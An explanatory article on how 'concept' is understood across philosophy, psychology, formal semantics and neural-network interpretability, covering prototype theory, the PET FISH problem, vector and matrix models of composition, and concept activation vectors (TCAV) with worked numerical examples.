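# Concepts as directions in neural networks, and what "concept" means across disciplines

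## What a concept is in philosophy, linguistics, psychology and machine learning

In philosophy and cognitive science, a concept is a building block of thought. Someone who thinks that the cat is asleep uses a concept of cats and a concept of being asleep, and can reuse them in thoughts about sleeping dogs or hungry cats. In machine learning, researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained neural networks, usually use the word to mean a property that a person can name and that an input has or lacks, such as the presence of a cat in a photograph. They often say that a network represents such a concept when they find a direction in its internal activity that tracks the property.

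Philosophers require that concepts can combine, which the other use of the word does not. Someone who has the concepts GREY and CAT (philosophers write the names of concepts in capitals) can think of grey cats, and the parts of that thought and their arrangement determine what it is about. Experiments can test whether directions in a network combine in a similar way, but only after researchers define what counts as a concept, a direction and a combination.

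### What kind of thing CAT is

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) divides accounts of what a concept is into three kinds. On the default view in cognitive science, the concept CAT is a mental representation, something like a word in the head that stands for cats. The best-known version is Jerry Fodor's language of thought hypothesis (1975), which holds that mental symbols have a grammar and that the content of a complex symbol depends on the contents of its parts and how they are combined. Its defenders argue that it explains how people can think an unbounded number of thoughts, since a finite stock of symbols could be recombined to form them.

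Daniel Dennett objected that an observer may sensibly say a chess computer thinks it is good to get its queen out early, even though its programmers know that no part of the program has that content. The objection also applies to neural networks, since a network's behaviour may fit a concept even if no part of the network represents it.

Other philosophers say that the concept CAT is an ability, roughly the ability to tell cats from everything else and to draw inferences about them. Michael Dummett preferred this view because he thought the alternative led to a regress. If understanding the word "cat" meant translating it into an inner symbol, we would still have to explain how someone understands that symbol. Critics usually reply that a sorting ability does little to explain how people can think endlessly many new thoughts, and that a mental representation may be the best explanation of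 the ability itself.

On the remaining view, concepts are abstract objects, the meanings of words rather than anything in a mind. Its defenders usually identify concepts with what Gottlob Frege called senses, or ways of presenting a thing. "George Orwell" and "Eric Blair" name the same man, but someone can learn something from being told that Orwell is Blair and not from being told that Orwell is Orwell, so the two names must differ in sense. This view allows for concepts that nobody will ever acquire. Its defenders say that we "grasp" concepts, but this is only a metaphor, and they still have to explain how a mind subject to cause and effect can have access to an abstract object.

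Interpretability researchers have adopted the first view, mostly without arguing for it. Looking for a concept inside a network makes sense only if a concept can be part of its internal workings. For someone who thinks concepts are abilities, behavioural tests might be enough to show that a network has a concept.

### What goes into CAT

If CAT is a mental representation, it may still have parts. For a long time philosophers assumed that these parts made up a definition, as UNMARRIED and MAN are supposed to make up BACHELOR. A definition of CAT would list conditions that every cat meets and nothing else does. This view was attractive because one list would explain how people learn the concept, how they sort things under it, and which things it applies to. But almost no definitions have survived scrutiny. Edmund Gettier published counterexamples to the definition of KNOWLEDGE in 1963, and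 philosophers have been trying to repair it since. Psychologists also objected that definitions don't explain why people judge apples to be more typical fruit than plums and classify apples as fruit more quickly, since all fruits meet the definition of FRUIT equally.

Eleanor Rosch's work in the 1970s led to prototype theory. In this theory, the concept CAT consists of properties that cats typically have (fur, whiskers, a tail, a habit of meowing), and an animal counts as a cat if it has enough of them. A hairless cat still counts, but it scores lower. These scores account for typicality, which is how good an example of a category people judge something to be. The theory has trouble explaining how concepts combine. A well-known example is PET FISH, because the goldfish people imagine resembles neither a typical pet nor a typical fish.

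According to exemplar theories, people remember particular cats rather than a summary of the category, and compare a new animal with the remembered cat most like it. In an example from the philosopher Nicholas Shea, someone might store memories of a metal spoon and a wooden one and judge other things by their similarity to either (Shea (2024), in *Concepts*).

There is also evidence that people use theories to categorize things. Frank Keil told children about an animal that was born a skunk but came to look and behave like a cat. Counting visible properties would make it a cat, but the children reliably said it was still a skunk. They seem to assume that something hidden makes an animal the kind it is.

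Most psychologists now accept that people use prototypes, exemplars and small theories on different occasions, even for the same category, but the implications for the word "concept" are disputed. Daniel Weiskopf holds that a person has several cat-concepts, one for each kind of structure, while Edouard Machery holds that psychology should drop the notion of a concept altogether. Shea keeps "concept" for the representation that refers to cats and calls the stored information about them a conception. This separates what CAT refers to from how people decide that something is a cat, two questions that the theory of definitions had treated as one. The answers can differ, as in Tyler Burge's example of a patient who believes that arthritis can occur in muscle. The patient's concept still refers to inflammation of the joints, so the belief is mistaken. Similarly, a list of the inputs that activate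 some part of a network is evidence about how that part sorts inputs, but it leaves open what, if anything, the part refers to.

### Meanings as sets and functions

Linguists in formal semantics use logic to describe meaning. The extension of "cat" is the set of all cats. Frege represented the same information as a function that returns true for cats and false for everything else. A name stands for an object, and a verb such as "conquered" stands for a function of two objects. "Caesar conquered Gaul" is true because this function returns true for Caesar and Gaul, while "Cicero conquered Gaul" is false because it returns false for Cicero and Gaul.

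Two words can have the same extension but different meanings. On an island where every pet is a cat and every cat is a pet, "cat" and "pet" have the same extension. Rudolf Carnap dealt with such cases in 1947 by also giving each expression an intension, which logicians now model as a function from possible situations to extensions. "Cat" and "pet" have different intensions because their extensions differ in at least one possible situation, such as one where someone brings a pet dog to the island.

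Both kinds of meaning can obey the principle of compositionality, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004) states as follows: the structure of a complex expression and the meanings of its constituents determine its meaning. Richard Montague's mathematical version says that for every grammatical rule $F$ that builds an expression out of parts $e_1,\ldots,e_k$ there is an operation $G$ on meanings such that

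$$m(F(e_1,\ldots,e_k)) = G(m(e_1),\ldots,m(e_k)),$$

where $m$ assigns meanings to expressions. If $F$ joins "the cat" to "is asleep", $G$ applies the function for being asleep to the cat. If $F$ puts "grey" in front of "cat", $G$ can take the set of grey things and the set of cats and keep what they share. (Plenty of adjectives need a subtler operation than that.)

The principle of compositionality is a weak constraint by itself. Theo Janssen proved in 1983 that almost any assignment of meanings becomes compositional if the grammatical rules can be chosen freely. Wlodek Zadrozny showed in 1994 that replacing the meanings with more elaborate ones, from which the originals can be recovered, has the same effect. Calling a system compositional is therefore informative only when there are independent grounds for the choice of parts and operations. This applies to neural networks too, because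 an analyst with enough freedom in choosing a function can nearly always find one that leads from the parts to the whole.

The main empirical argument for compositionality rests on two facts about speakers. The first, productivity, is that people understand sentences they have never met before, although they can't do the same with an unfamiliar simple word like "lugubrious". The second, systematicity, is that someone who understands "the dog is asleep" and "the cat is awake" can generally also understand "the dog is awake" and "the cat is asleep". Both facts are what one would expect if meanings are compositional. It is less clear how far systematicity extends, since someone who understands "within an hour" and "without a watch" may not understand "within a watch". Idioms are also an exception, because people don't work out the meaning of "pull strings" from the meanings of its words.

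Large language models complicate the argument because they handle new sentences well. If they do so without processing them compositionally, then productivity and systematicity don't require compositionality. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes three kinds of compositionality, a distinction it takes from the philosopher Ryan Nefdt. A system has outcome compositionality if its inputs and outputs look compositional, state compositionality if its complex structures can be analysed compositionally, and process compositionality if it computes the whole from the parts. Good performance on new sentences establishes outcome compositionality, but doesn't settle whether a system has state or process compositionality.

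Gareth Evans's generality constraint (1982) is a closely related requirement on thinkers. A person who can think that *a* is F must also be able to think that *a* is G, for every property G they have a conception of, and that *b* is F, for any other thing *b* they can think about. For example, someone who can think that the cat is asleep, and who has the idea of being hungry, must be able to think that the cat is hungry. Evans exempted combinations that cross categories, such as "Caesar is prime", and conceded that the constraint might be an ideal that actual thinkers only approximate. Clapp and Duhau (2011), in *Varieties of the Generality Constraint*, point out that it leaves open what sort of ability the thinker needs, what it takes to entertain a thought, and how many of the recombinations are required. Strict answers to all three questions produce a constraint that ordinary people may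 fail, while lax answers make it trivial. Anyone who claims that a network meets or fails the constraint therefore has to specify which version they mean.

### What machine learning researchers mean by a concept

Definitions in machine learning are more modest and serve a practical purpose. *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* (Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues, 2024) describes several used in explainable AI, the effort to make AI systems' decisions understandable to people. One survey it cites defines concepts as human-interpretable, high-level features of the input that matter to the model's decision. The most common approach ties a concept to language, for instance to an entry in WordNet, a database that arranges sets of English synonyms in a hierarchy. In work on images, a concept may also be a meaningful region of a picture. In practice, researchers often specify a concept by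 example, using one set of pictures that show it and another set that don't.

A set of labelled examples is only a sample of a concept's extension, the things the concept applies to. If every cat in the set is a pet and every pet is a cat, the examples don't determine which property the researcher means, and a classifier trained on them may learn either one, or a background feature such as a sofa. Training sets often have this flaw. Labelled examples also don't supply a rule for combining concepts, so separate sets for "grey" and "cat" don't determine how a network should treat a grey cat.

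A WordNet entry specifies meaning better, because it identifies a particular sense of a word and places it among others. Researchers can also combine "fluffy" and "ear" into "fluffy ear", but they do the combining in English. Lee and colleagues list it among the field's known problems that finding "fluffy" and "ear" in a model doesn't imply that the model has the composite. They also observe that the concepts in this literature are only loosely related to one another and lack the structure needed to define complex concepts from basic ones.

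Interpretability research on language models has its own definition. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call a concept a qualitative characteristic that may or may not be present in a given input, and they specify it with a description in ordinary language. One of their examples, from a collection of news headlines, is "cats or cat-related topics". Like Frege's function, a concept in this sense returns true or false, but it applies to an entire text rather than to an animal. The sentences "the cat is asleep and the dog is awake" and "the dog is asleep and the cat is awake" both mention a cat, a dog, sleep and waking, so a list of the characteristics present would be the same for both unless it included one for the combination itself. This definition leaves out the *a* in "*a* is F", and so it leaves out the combining of individuals with properties that systematicity and the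 generality constraint are about.

None of these definitions places the concept inside the network, but many interpretability researchers do, and they speak of it as a direction.

### Directions in activation space

For each input, every layer of a neural network computes a list of numbers, its activation vector. In a language model there is one such list for each token, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Take a layer with only two numbers, where a real one has hundreds or thousands, so that each activation vector is a point on a sheet of graph paper. Suppose an image model gives these vectors for three photographs:

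| Photograph | Activation vector |
|---|---|
| A cat indoors by day | (4, 3) |
| A car at night | (−3, 4) |
| A cat outdoors at night | (1, 7) |

A direction is a vector of length 1. Let the direction for cats be $u = (0.8, 0.6)$. The inner product of an activation with $u$ measures how far the activation extends along that direction. It is calculated by multiplying the matching entries and adding the results. The indoor cat gives $4 \times 0.8 + 3 \times 0.6 = 5$. The car gives $-2.4 + 2.4 = 0$, so its vector is orthogonal, or at right angles, to the cat direction. The cat at night gives $0.8 + 4.2 = 5$, the same as the cat indoors. Researchers interpret the inner product as how strongly the property is present.

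Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. It is the inner product divided by the product of the two lengths, and it ranges from 1 for vectors that point the same way, through 0 for orthogonal ones, to −1 for opposites. The indoor cat's vector has a cosine of 1 with $u$. The vector for the cat at night has the same inner product with $u$ but a cosine of about 0.71, because it also has a component orthogonal to $u$, which makes it longer (about 7.07 against 5).

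Let $v = (-0.6, 0.8)$ be a direction for night scenes. The indoor cat is then $5u$, the car is $5v$, and the cat at night is $5u + 5v$, the sum of the other two. This example illustrates the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that the network encodes each property as a direction and that an activation is a sum of directions, each weighted by how strongly its property is present. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) states the hypothesis for the transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. In that statement, many human-interpretable concepts correspond to directions in the vector that the layers pass along and update, and the model's computations are non-linear operations on them.

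A sheet of paper has room for only two mutually orthogonal directions. Many researchers suspect that real networks store more properties than they have dimensions by using directions that are only nearly orthogonal, which they call superposition. The usual tool for separating these directions is a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that reconstructs each activation from a few units out of a large set.

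Defining a concept as a direction adds what the other definitions lacked, something inside the network that researchers can measure and change. Directions can also be combined by adding them, but the sum is the same in any order. If a sentence's vector were only the sum of directions for cats, dogs and chasing, then "the cat chased the dog" and "the dog chased the cat" would have the same vector. A network that distinguishes these sentences must represent more than this sum, and the hypothesis that concepts are directions doesn't specify what else.

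### When a network represents a concept

It is easy to find a direction that correlates with cats, and a correlation may mean very little. The philosopher Timo Freiesleben complained that machine learning researchers were vague about what representing a concept involves, and proposed two conditions (Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*). A part of a model represents a learned concept if

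1. the part is active when the model meets instances of the concept (coactivation), and
2. removing or manipulating the part takes away or changes the work that the concept does in the model's predictions (functional role).

His example is addition. A part of a network represents addition if it is active whenever the network adds, and if removing it makes the network fail at sums it could solve before. A part can be a variable, a parameter or a combination of these, so a direction qualifies. For the cats in the table, the second test means subtracting the cat component. For the cat at night, this gives $(1, 7) - 5u = (-3, 4)$, the vector of the car. If the model then stops outputting "cat" but still outputs "night", it was using the direction to represent the concept. If it still outputs "cat", the direction contained the information but the model did not use it, at least not in that form.

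Freiesleben deliberately uses a weak standard. He counts as a human concept any concept that at least one person uses and can communicate about. He uses "representation" in the sense in which the variable *m* represents mass in a scientific model, and he makes no claim about anything like a mind. He mentions compositionality as a further role one might require of concepts, but he does not require it. Therefore, even if a direction passes both of his tests, we may not know whether the network's concept CAT can combine with GREY. Even by this standard, he found the evidence for concepts in single units very weak, because the units often responded only weakly to the concepts and did not share their functional role.

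Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, draw a similar pair of conditions from theories of mental representation, that a representation carries information and that the system uses it. They add that a representation must be able to be wrong. Suppose flies, and occasionally bees, trigger a neural state in a frog. If the state means whatever causes it, then it means "fly or bee" and the frog is never mistaken. The standard solution is to appeal to the state's function, which is to detect flies because evolution selected it for that. Training might give part of a network a function in the same way. A cat direction that also responds to foxes raises the same problem. Unless we specify the direction's function, we can't tell whether it misrepresents foxes as cats or correctly represents a wider, unnamed class of animals.

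What a direction stands for is easily confused with the direction itself. In a 2024 post, *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, the philosopher Iwan Williams traced much of the confusion to the word "feature", quoting two papers that shaped the field. In one, weights connect features to each other, so features must be inside the network. In the other, neurons respond to features, so features must be in the picture or in the world. Philosophers distinguish the vehicle of a representation, the internal thing that does the representing, such as a neuron or a direction, from its content, which is what it represents, such as cats. Peng and colleagues use "feature" for a kind of vehicle, a number computed inside the network, and "concept" for a content. Defenders of mental representations instead use "concept" for the vehicle together with its content.

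Contents can combine simply. A grey cat, for example, is just something that is both grey and a cat. But the vehicle a network uses for grey cats need not contain its vehicle for grey, or have any regular relation to it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) lists as an open question for the field how simple vehicles, which represent objects and properties, combine into complex ones that represent whole facts.

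## Why the concept PET FISH is hard to build from its parts

PET FISH is the standard hard case for the view that concepts, in the philosophers' sense, are summaries of typical examples. A guppy is about as typical as a pet fish can be, but it is not a typical pet, like a cat or dog, or a typical fish, like a cod or trout. It is hard to see how combining a summary of typical pets with a summary of typical fish could produce one that fits a guppy so well.

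### The guppy and the minimum rule

Daniel Osherson and Edward Smith turned this into an argument in 1981. Most psychologists who favoured prototypes relied on fuzzy set theory, which Lotfi Zadeh had introduced in 1965, to explain how concepts combine. An ordinary set either contains a thing or doesn't. A fuzzy set has a characteristic function, which gives each thing a number between 0 and 1 for the degree to which it belongs. If $c_P$ is the function for pets and $c_F$ the one for fish, the function for pet fish is

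$$c_{P\&F}(x) = \min(c_P(x),\, c_F(x)).$$

When the only values are 0 and 1, this is ordinary set intersection.

Smith and Osherson (1982), in *Conceptual Combination And Fuzzy Set Theory*, illustrated the argument with numbers. Suppose a guppy scores 0.70 as a pet and 0.30 as a fish. The minimum rule then gives it 0.30 as a pet fish, but intuitively it should score above 0.70. (Their calculation switches to 0.80 for the guppy as a fish, presumably by a slip, but the result is too low either way.) Other numbers wouldn't help, because the minimum of two numbers never exceeds either of them. Multiplying the scores gives 0.21, averaging them gives 0.50, and taking the maximum gives 0.70, all of which are too low. Using the maximum also leaves no obvious rule for "pet or fish".

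The 1981 argument rested on its authors' intuitions, so they ran an experiment with pictures of 48 objects. One group of 20 people rated how good an example each picture was of an adjective such as "brown", another group did the same for a noun such as "apple", and a third for the whole phrase. These are the average ratings on a ten-point scale for pictures that had the property in question:

| How the adjective bears on the noun | Example | Adjective | Noun | Phrase |
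|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bearing | unsliced apple | 8.71 | 7.25 | 8.65 |
| Counts in favour | red apple | 8.50 | 7.81 | 8.87 |
| Counts against | brown apple | 6.93 | 3.54 | 8.52 |

Smith and Osherson had expected the minimum rule to work for phrases like "unsliced apple", but it failed even there. For phrases like "brown apple", the rating exceeded the minimum by about half the scale and also exceeded the maximum, as it does for the guppy.

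### Whether concepts can be prototypes

In *The red herring and the pet fish*, Fodor and Lepore (1996) drew the strongest conclusion from such cases, that concepts can't be prototypes. They argued that concepts must be compositional because people can think an unbounded number of thoughts. Prototypes aren't compositional, because the prototypes of PET and FISH don't determine the prototype of PET FISH. Fodor and Lepore held that even the most trivial phrases cause trouble, not only rather exotic ones, as other researchers had suggested. They considered it about as certain as any result in cognitive science that concepts don't have a statistical structure. Some complex concepts seem to have no prototype at all, such as CHAIRS THAT WERE PURCHASED ON A WEDNESDAY, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Fodor himself thought that concepts such as DOG are atoms with no internal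 structure.

The argument assumes that a complex concept must have the same kind of structure as its parts, one of two assumptions that Laurence and Margolis (1999) made explicit in *Review of Jerry A. Fodor’s Concepts Where Cognitive Science Went Wrong*. Fodor's own theory violates this assumption, because DOG refers to dogs through a causal law connecting dogs with the concept, but DOG OWNER gets its reference from its parts by a rule. A prototype theorist could likewise say that prototypes determine what PET and FISH apply to, and that a rule then determines what PET FISH applies to.

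The argument also assumes that a concept is only a prototype. Many psychologists think a concept has both a core, which determines what it refers to, and a prototype, which people use to identify examples quickly. In that case, only the cores have to combine. But it is unclear what the cores are. If they are definitions, we face the old problem that definitions are hard to find. Laurence and Margolis suspect that the cores are atoms. If so, Fodor was right about the part of a concept that combines but wrong to leave out the rest.

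Kamp and Partee (1995), in *Prototype theory and compositionality*, replaced fuzzy logic with supervaluation theory, which considers all the acceptable ways of making a vague word precise. The degree to which something is an apple is then, roughly, the share of these ways under which it counts as one. This removes some absurd results. In fuzzy logic, something that is an apple to degree 0.5 is also "an apple that is not an apple" to degree 0.5, whereas in supervaluation theory that degree is 0. But the guppy problem remains. Whenever something counts as a striped apple under one way of making the words precise, it also counts as striped and as an apple, so the score for the phrase still can't exceed the score for either word.

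Kamp and Partee therefore separated typicality from membership. Hampton and Jönsson note in *Typicality and Compositionality* that robins are more typical birds than ostriches, but both are indisputably birds. Likewise, a guppy that somebody keeps is a fish to degree 1 and a pet to degree 1, so the minimum rule correctly makes it a pet fish to degree 1. The 0.30 measured typicality, and there is no reason to expect typicality to follow a rule for membership. Kamp and Partee allow, though, that the prototype does determine membership for some concepts.

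Experiments by the psychologist James Hampton suggest there may be many such concepts. He asked 36 people whether each of 43 activities was a sport and whether it was a game. Four weeks later he asked them which activities were "sports which are games" or "games which are sports". They accepted 54% of the activities they had earlier called sports but not games, and 25% of those they had called games but not sports. The opposite inconsistency, rejecting an activity they had put in both categories, occurred only 11% of the time (Hampton (2017), in *Compositionality and Concepts*). These were yes-or-no judgements about membership, so the distinction between membership and typicality doesn't account for the inconsistencies.

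Hampton's explanation is that people pool the attributes of the two concepts. Suppose "sport" and "game" each have three attributes, and an activity needs at least two of a concept's attributes to belong to it. The combined concept has six attributes, and an activity needs at least four. An activity with all three sport attributes and one game attribute then counts as a sport that is a game, even though it doesn't count as a game.

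Pooling the attributes of the parts doesn't fully explain the combination. When people listed and rated attributes, an attribute's importance for the parts predicted its importance for the combination well (a correlation of about 0.8), but some attributes disappeared and new ones emerged. For "pets that are birds", the attributes "cuddly" (from pets) and "fly south in winter" (from birds) disappeared, and "lives in cages" and "talks" emerged. Hampton concludes that the parts and their arrangement don't always determine the meaning of a phrase.

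Most philosophers and linguists find that unacceptable. In *Prototypes as Compositional Components of Concepts*, Del Pinal sets out conditions that a compositional account of prototypes would have to meet. Semantic locality requires that every feature in a phrase's prototype come from the prototype of one of its parts. Uniform modification requires the same operation for every phrase of the same grammatical kind. A model that Smith, Osherson and two colleagues proposed in *Combining Prototypes* (1988) meets both conditions. It builds PURPLE APPLE by setting the colour dimension of APPLE to purple, giving colour more weight and leaving everything else unchanged.

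Emergent features are a problem for this model. In a 2000 study by Johnson and Keil, people listed spiked tyres as a feature of an "arctic bicycle", although they are typical of neither bicycles nor the Arctic. Few people can have encountered an arctic bicycle before, so they presumably inferred this feature from what they know. Del Pinal replies that the prototypes of single words contain more than statistical averages, including information about what things are for, and that context selects which part of this goes into the combination. On this account, general beliefs have no further influence after that selection. Whether this is enough to produce spiked tyres depends on how much knowledge we include in the meaning of "bicycle".

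### Red, skilful, fake and alleged

PET FISH is at least simple in one respect: pet fish are the things that are both pets and fish. Many phrases that combine an adjective with a noun don't work like this. Partee (2007), in *Compositionality and coercion in semantics*, reviews the usual classification:

| Class | Examples | What the phrase applies to |
|---|---|---|
| Intersective | carnivorous, red | The overlap of the adjective's set and the noun's |
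| Subsective | skilful, good | Some of the things in the noun's set |
| Privative | fake, counterfeit | Only things outside the noun's set |
| Plain non-subsective | alleged, potential | Things that may or may not be in the noun's set |

If Rex is a carnivorous mammal and a pet, then Rex is a carnivorous pet. But if Francis is a skilful surgeon and a violinist, it doesn't follow that Francis is a skilful violinist. Set intersection requires the adjective to contribute the same set whatever the noun, and no single set of skilful things picks out both the skilful surgeons among the surgeons and the skilful violinists among the violinists. Intersection is even less suitable for "fake gun", because a fake gun is not a gun, but intersecting the set of guns with any other set yields only guns.

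"Small" seems to behave like "skilful", since a small elephant is an elephant but not a small animal. Partee follows Hans Kamp in treating similar words such as "tall" as intersective but dependent on context. The noun usually suggests a standard of comparison, but other things can change it. A really tall snowman built by a two-year-old may be much shorter than a really tall one built by linguistics students. English also marks the difference between the two kinds of adjective, with "skilful *as* a surgeon" but "tall *for* an East Coast mountain". On this analysis, "small elephant" is an intersection once the context has fixed what counts as small, but the standard for elephants doesn't apply to mice. Even the meaning of "red" varies somewhat with the noun, since a red Ferrari is red on the outside and a red watermelon is red on the inside.

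Richard Montague and others covered all four classes by treating an adjective as a function from the meaning of a noun to the meaning of the phrase. This account is fully compositional, so a phrase whose meaning isn't an intersection is not necessarily a counterexample to compositionality. But the account rules out very little, since a function can turn any noun meaning into any other.

Partee proposes dropping the privative class, which would narrow the options. The question "Is that gun real or fake?" makes sense only if "gun" temporarily covers fake guns too, and in this wider sense a fake gun is a kind of gun. Her evidence comes from Polish, where a speaker can put an adjective at one end of a sentence and its noun at the other. This works with the words for "large", "skilful" and "counterfeit", but not with the word for "alleged". Del Pinal (2015), in *Dual Content Semantics, privative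 adjectives, and dynamic compositionality*, explains such phrases by giving nouns two components, one that determines what they apply to and another that doesn't, and argues that explaining "fake" requires the second. If that is right, the kind of information in prototypes helps explain combinations that are hard to describe using sets alone.

### Regions, vectors and matrices

Researchers tried to represent concepts geometrically long before they looked for directions in large language models. In *Conceptual Spaces* (2000), the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors represented things as points in a space with meaningful dimensions, such as hue, size or sweetness. He proposed that natural properties are convex regions, so anything between two members is also a member. For example, any shade between two reds is red. A concept such as APPLE consists of several regions, such as one for colour and one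 for shape, and its prototype lies near the middle of those regions.

A geometric model helps explain how a guppy can be a typical pet fish without being a typical fish or a typical pet. In a space with one dimension, fish might occupy the stretch from 0 to 6, centred at 3, and pets the stretch from 5 to 11, centred at 8. Pet fish fall in the overlap from 5 to 6, so a guppy at 5.5 is at the centre of that category but 2.5 away from the centre of each larger one. The model doesn't explain why goldfish in particular are typical pet fish, because that depends on which fish people keep, and the regions don't represent that.

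A different tradition, distributional semantics, obtained its vectors by counting how often words occur near each other. If "dog" occurs near "eat" 6 times in some text, near "sleep" 5 times and near "run" 7 times, its vector is (6, 5, 7). Words with similar meanings tend to get similar vectors, but this doesn't settle how to represent phrases. *Vector-based Models of Semantic Composition* (Mitchell and Lapata, 2008) compared several ways of combining the vectors of two words, including adding them and multiplying them entry by entry. Multiplication did better on a test of sentence similarity.

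Two years later, Baroni and Zamparelli (2010), in *Nouns are vectors, adjectives are matrices*, applied Montague's idea to these vectors. They represented the noun as a vector $v$ and the adjective as a matrix $B$, a grid of numbers that turns one vector into another, so that the phrase is $p = Bv$. One of their examples is "green", which concerns colour in "green chair" and politics in "green initiative". To see the difference, take made-up counts for four context words, "sit", "law", "paint" and "climate", in that order:

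$$\text{chair} = (6,0,1,0), \quad \text{initiative} = (0,6,0,1), \quad \text{green} = (0,0,4,4).$$

As a matrix, "green" could keep every entry of the noun, add half of the "sit" entry to "paint" and add half of the "law" entry to "climate":

$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.5 & 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

For "green chair", the "paint" entry is then $0.5 \times 6 + 1 = 4$ and the "climate" entry is 0. The three methods give:

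| Method | green chair | green initiative |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | (6, 0, 5, 4) | (0, 6, 4, 5) |
| Entry-by-entry multiplication | (0, 0, 4, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 4) |
| Matrix | (6, 0, 4, 0) | (0, 6, 0, 4) |

Adding the vectors for "green" and "chair" links the chair to the climate. Multiplying them selects the right sense of "green" but loses the fact that people sit on chairs. The matrix avoids both problems, but only because its entries suit these two nouns.

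Baroni and Zamparelli learned their matrices from a collection of about 2.8 billion words, using 36 adjectives and 26,440 phrases. For each phrase, they fitted the adjective's matrix to the other phrases containing that adjective, applied it to the noun's vector, and ranked about 41,000 words and phrases by how close their vectors were to the result. The phrase's own vector, which they had built directly from word counts, had a median rank of 170. The median was 257 when they added the adjective's and noun's vectors instead, and 448 when they used the noun's vector alone. Multiplying the two vectors did far worse, contrary to Mitchell and Lapata's result.

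Matrices were therefore the best method, but for more than a quarter of the phrases the right vector wasn't in the top 1,000. Each matrix also contains 90,000 numbers and needs hundreds of example phrases, whereas people can use a new adjective with nouns they already know. None of the 36 adjectives was privative, such as "fake". Since the test measured similarity of use, even a perfect score for "fake gun" wouldn't have shown whether the model treats a fake gun as a gun.

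Neither addition nor entry-by-entry multiplication depends on order, so both give "house boat" and "boat house" the same vector. Coecke, Sadrzadeh and Clark (2010), in *Mathematical Foundations for a Compositional Distributional Model of Meaning*, let grammar determine how vectors combine. A noun has the type $n$ and a sentence the type $s$. A transitive verb such as "likes" has the type $n^r s\, n^l$, which means that it needs a noun on each side to produce a sentence. In "John likes Mary" the nouns cancel the verb's two open places and leave $s$. Each such cancellation corresponds to a linear operation on vectors, as *Compositional Operators in Distributional Semantics* (2014) explains. The verb is a tensor, here a three-dimensional array of numbers $T$, and if $a$ is the vector for John and $b$ the vector for Mary, the $k$-th entry of the sentence's vector is

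$$s_k = \sum_{i,j} a_i\, T_{ikj}\, b_j.$$

Swapping John and Mary generally changes the result. All sentences also end up in the same space, so researchers can compare sentences with different structures. An earlier proposal, which used tensor products to pair words with their grammatical roles, didn't allow this. An adjective takes one noun and returns something that behaves like a noun, so in this scheme it is a matrix, as in Baroni and Zamparelli's model. But the representations can get very large. If nouns and sentences both have 300 dimensions, a single transitive verb needs 27 million numbers. Coecke and colleagues left the practical implementation for later work.

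### Tests for a vector

Adding vectors is enough to make a guppy a better example of a pet fish than of a pet or a fish. If the vectors for "pet" and "fish" are orthogonal and equally long, a guppy whose vector is their sum has a cosine of 1 with the sum and only about 0.71 with each part. But the same arithmetic makes the best example of a fake gun something halfway between "fake" and "gun", so anyone who claims that a vector in a network is a concept in the philosophers' sense needs harder tests than the guppy.

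A network's fish direction could track whether something is a fish or how typical a fish it is. If guppies score low on that direction but the network still treats them as fish, the direction measures typicality, and the network must represent their membership in the category some other way.

Researchers should also specify the rule of combination in advance and test it on phrases they left out when fitting it, as Baroni and Zamparelli did, because a good fit means little otherwise. The rule should support the right inferences for different adjectives: a skilful surgeon is a surgeon, a fake gun is not a gun in the ordinary sense, and an alleged thief may or may not be a thief. Simple addition has trouble with this because adding an orthogonal direction for "fake" to the vector for "gun" leaves the gun component unchanged.

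A combined concept can have emergent features, which belong to neither of its parts. If the vector for "arctic bicycle" encodes spiked tyres and neither word's vector does, the network has added that feature from its general knowledge. People do this too, so it isn't a defect in the network, but the rule for combining the two vectors doesn't explain the feature.

Finally, a concept has to stay the same in different combinations. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, point out that if a network uses a matrix $A$ to mark a position in a structure, a property with the direction $v$ will also appear along the direction $Av$. A method that searches for directions would then list one property as two features. So if researchers found a direction for PET using the word on its own, that direction might be missing from the network's vector for "pet fish", even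 if the network used the same concept in both.

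## How an image classifier's concept of stripes is measured

An image classifier could recognise zebras by their stripes or by other cues, such as their shape or the grassland around them. Its output doesn't show which, because it includes a score for "zebra" but none for "striped". In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues proposed a way to measure how much the zebra score depends on stripes, called testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV). They used "concept" in the interpretability sense. They applied TCAV to two widely used image classifiers, GoogLeNet and Inception V3.

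### From striped pictures to a score

The analyst collects pictures of striped things and a second set of random pictures. (Thirty pictures per concept were enough in one test.) The analyst runs all of them through the network and records the activation vector at one chosen layer for each picture. The analyst then trains a linear classifier to separate the striped pictures' vectors from the others, which gives a flat boundary in activation space. The concept activation vector is perpendicular to this boundary and points towards the striped side. Scaled to length 1, it is a direction $v$ for stripes.

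If the classifier succeeds, the layer contains information about stripes, but the network may not use it. (Researchers also need controls to rule out that the classifier did the work itself.) The analyst therefore calculates what would happen to the zebra score if an activation moved slightly towards "striped". Let $a$ be the activation vector for a picture $x$, and let $h(a)$ be the zebra score that the rest of the network computes from it. The sensitivity of the score to stripes is the directional derivative

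$$S(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{h(a + \epsilon v) - h(a)}{\epsilon} = \nabla h(a) \cdot v,$$

where the gradient $\nabla h(a)$ lists how fast the score rises as each entry of $a$ increases. Suppose the layer has only two numbers and $v = (0.6, 0.8)$. If the gradient for one zebra picture is $(2, 1)$, then $S = 1.2 + 0.8 = 2$, and a step of 0.01 along $v$ raises the zebra score by about 0.02. If the gradient for another picture is $(1, -2)$, then $S = 0.6 - 1.6 = -1$, and the same step lowers the score.

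The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures for which $S$ is positive. If $S$ is positive for 90 out of 100 pictures, the score is 0.9. Only the sign of $S$ counts, so a score of 0.9 can come from large effects or tiny ones.

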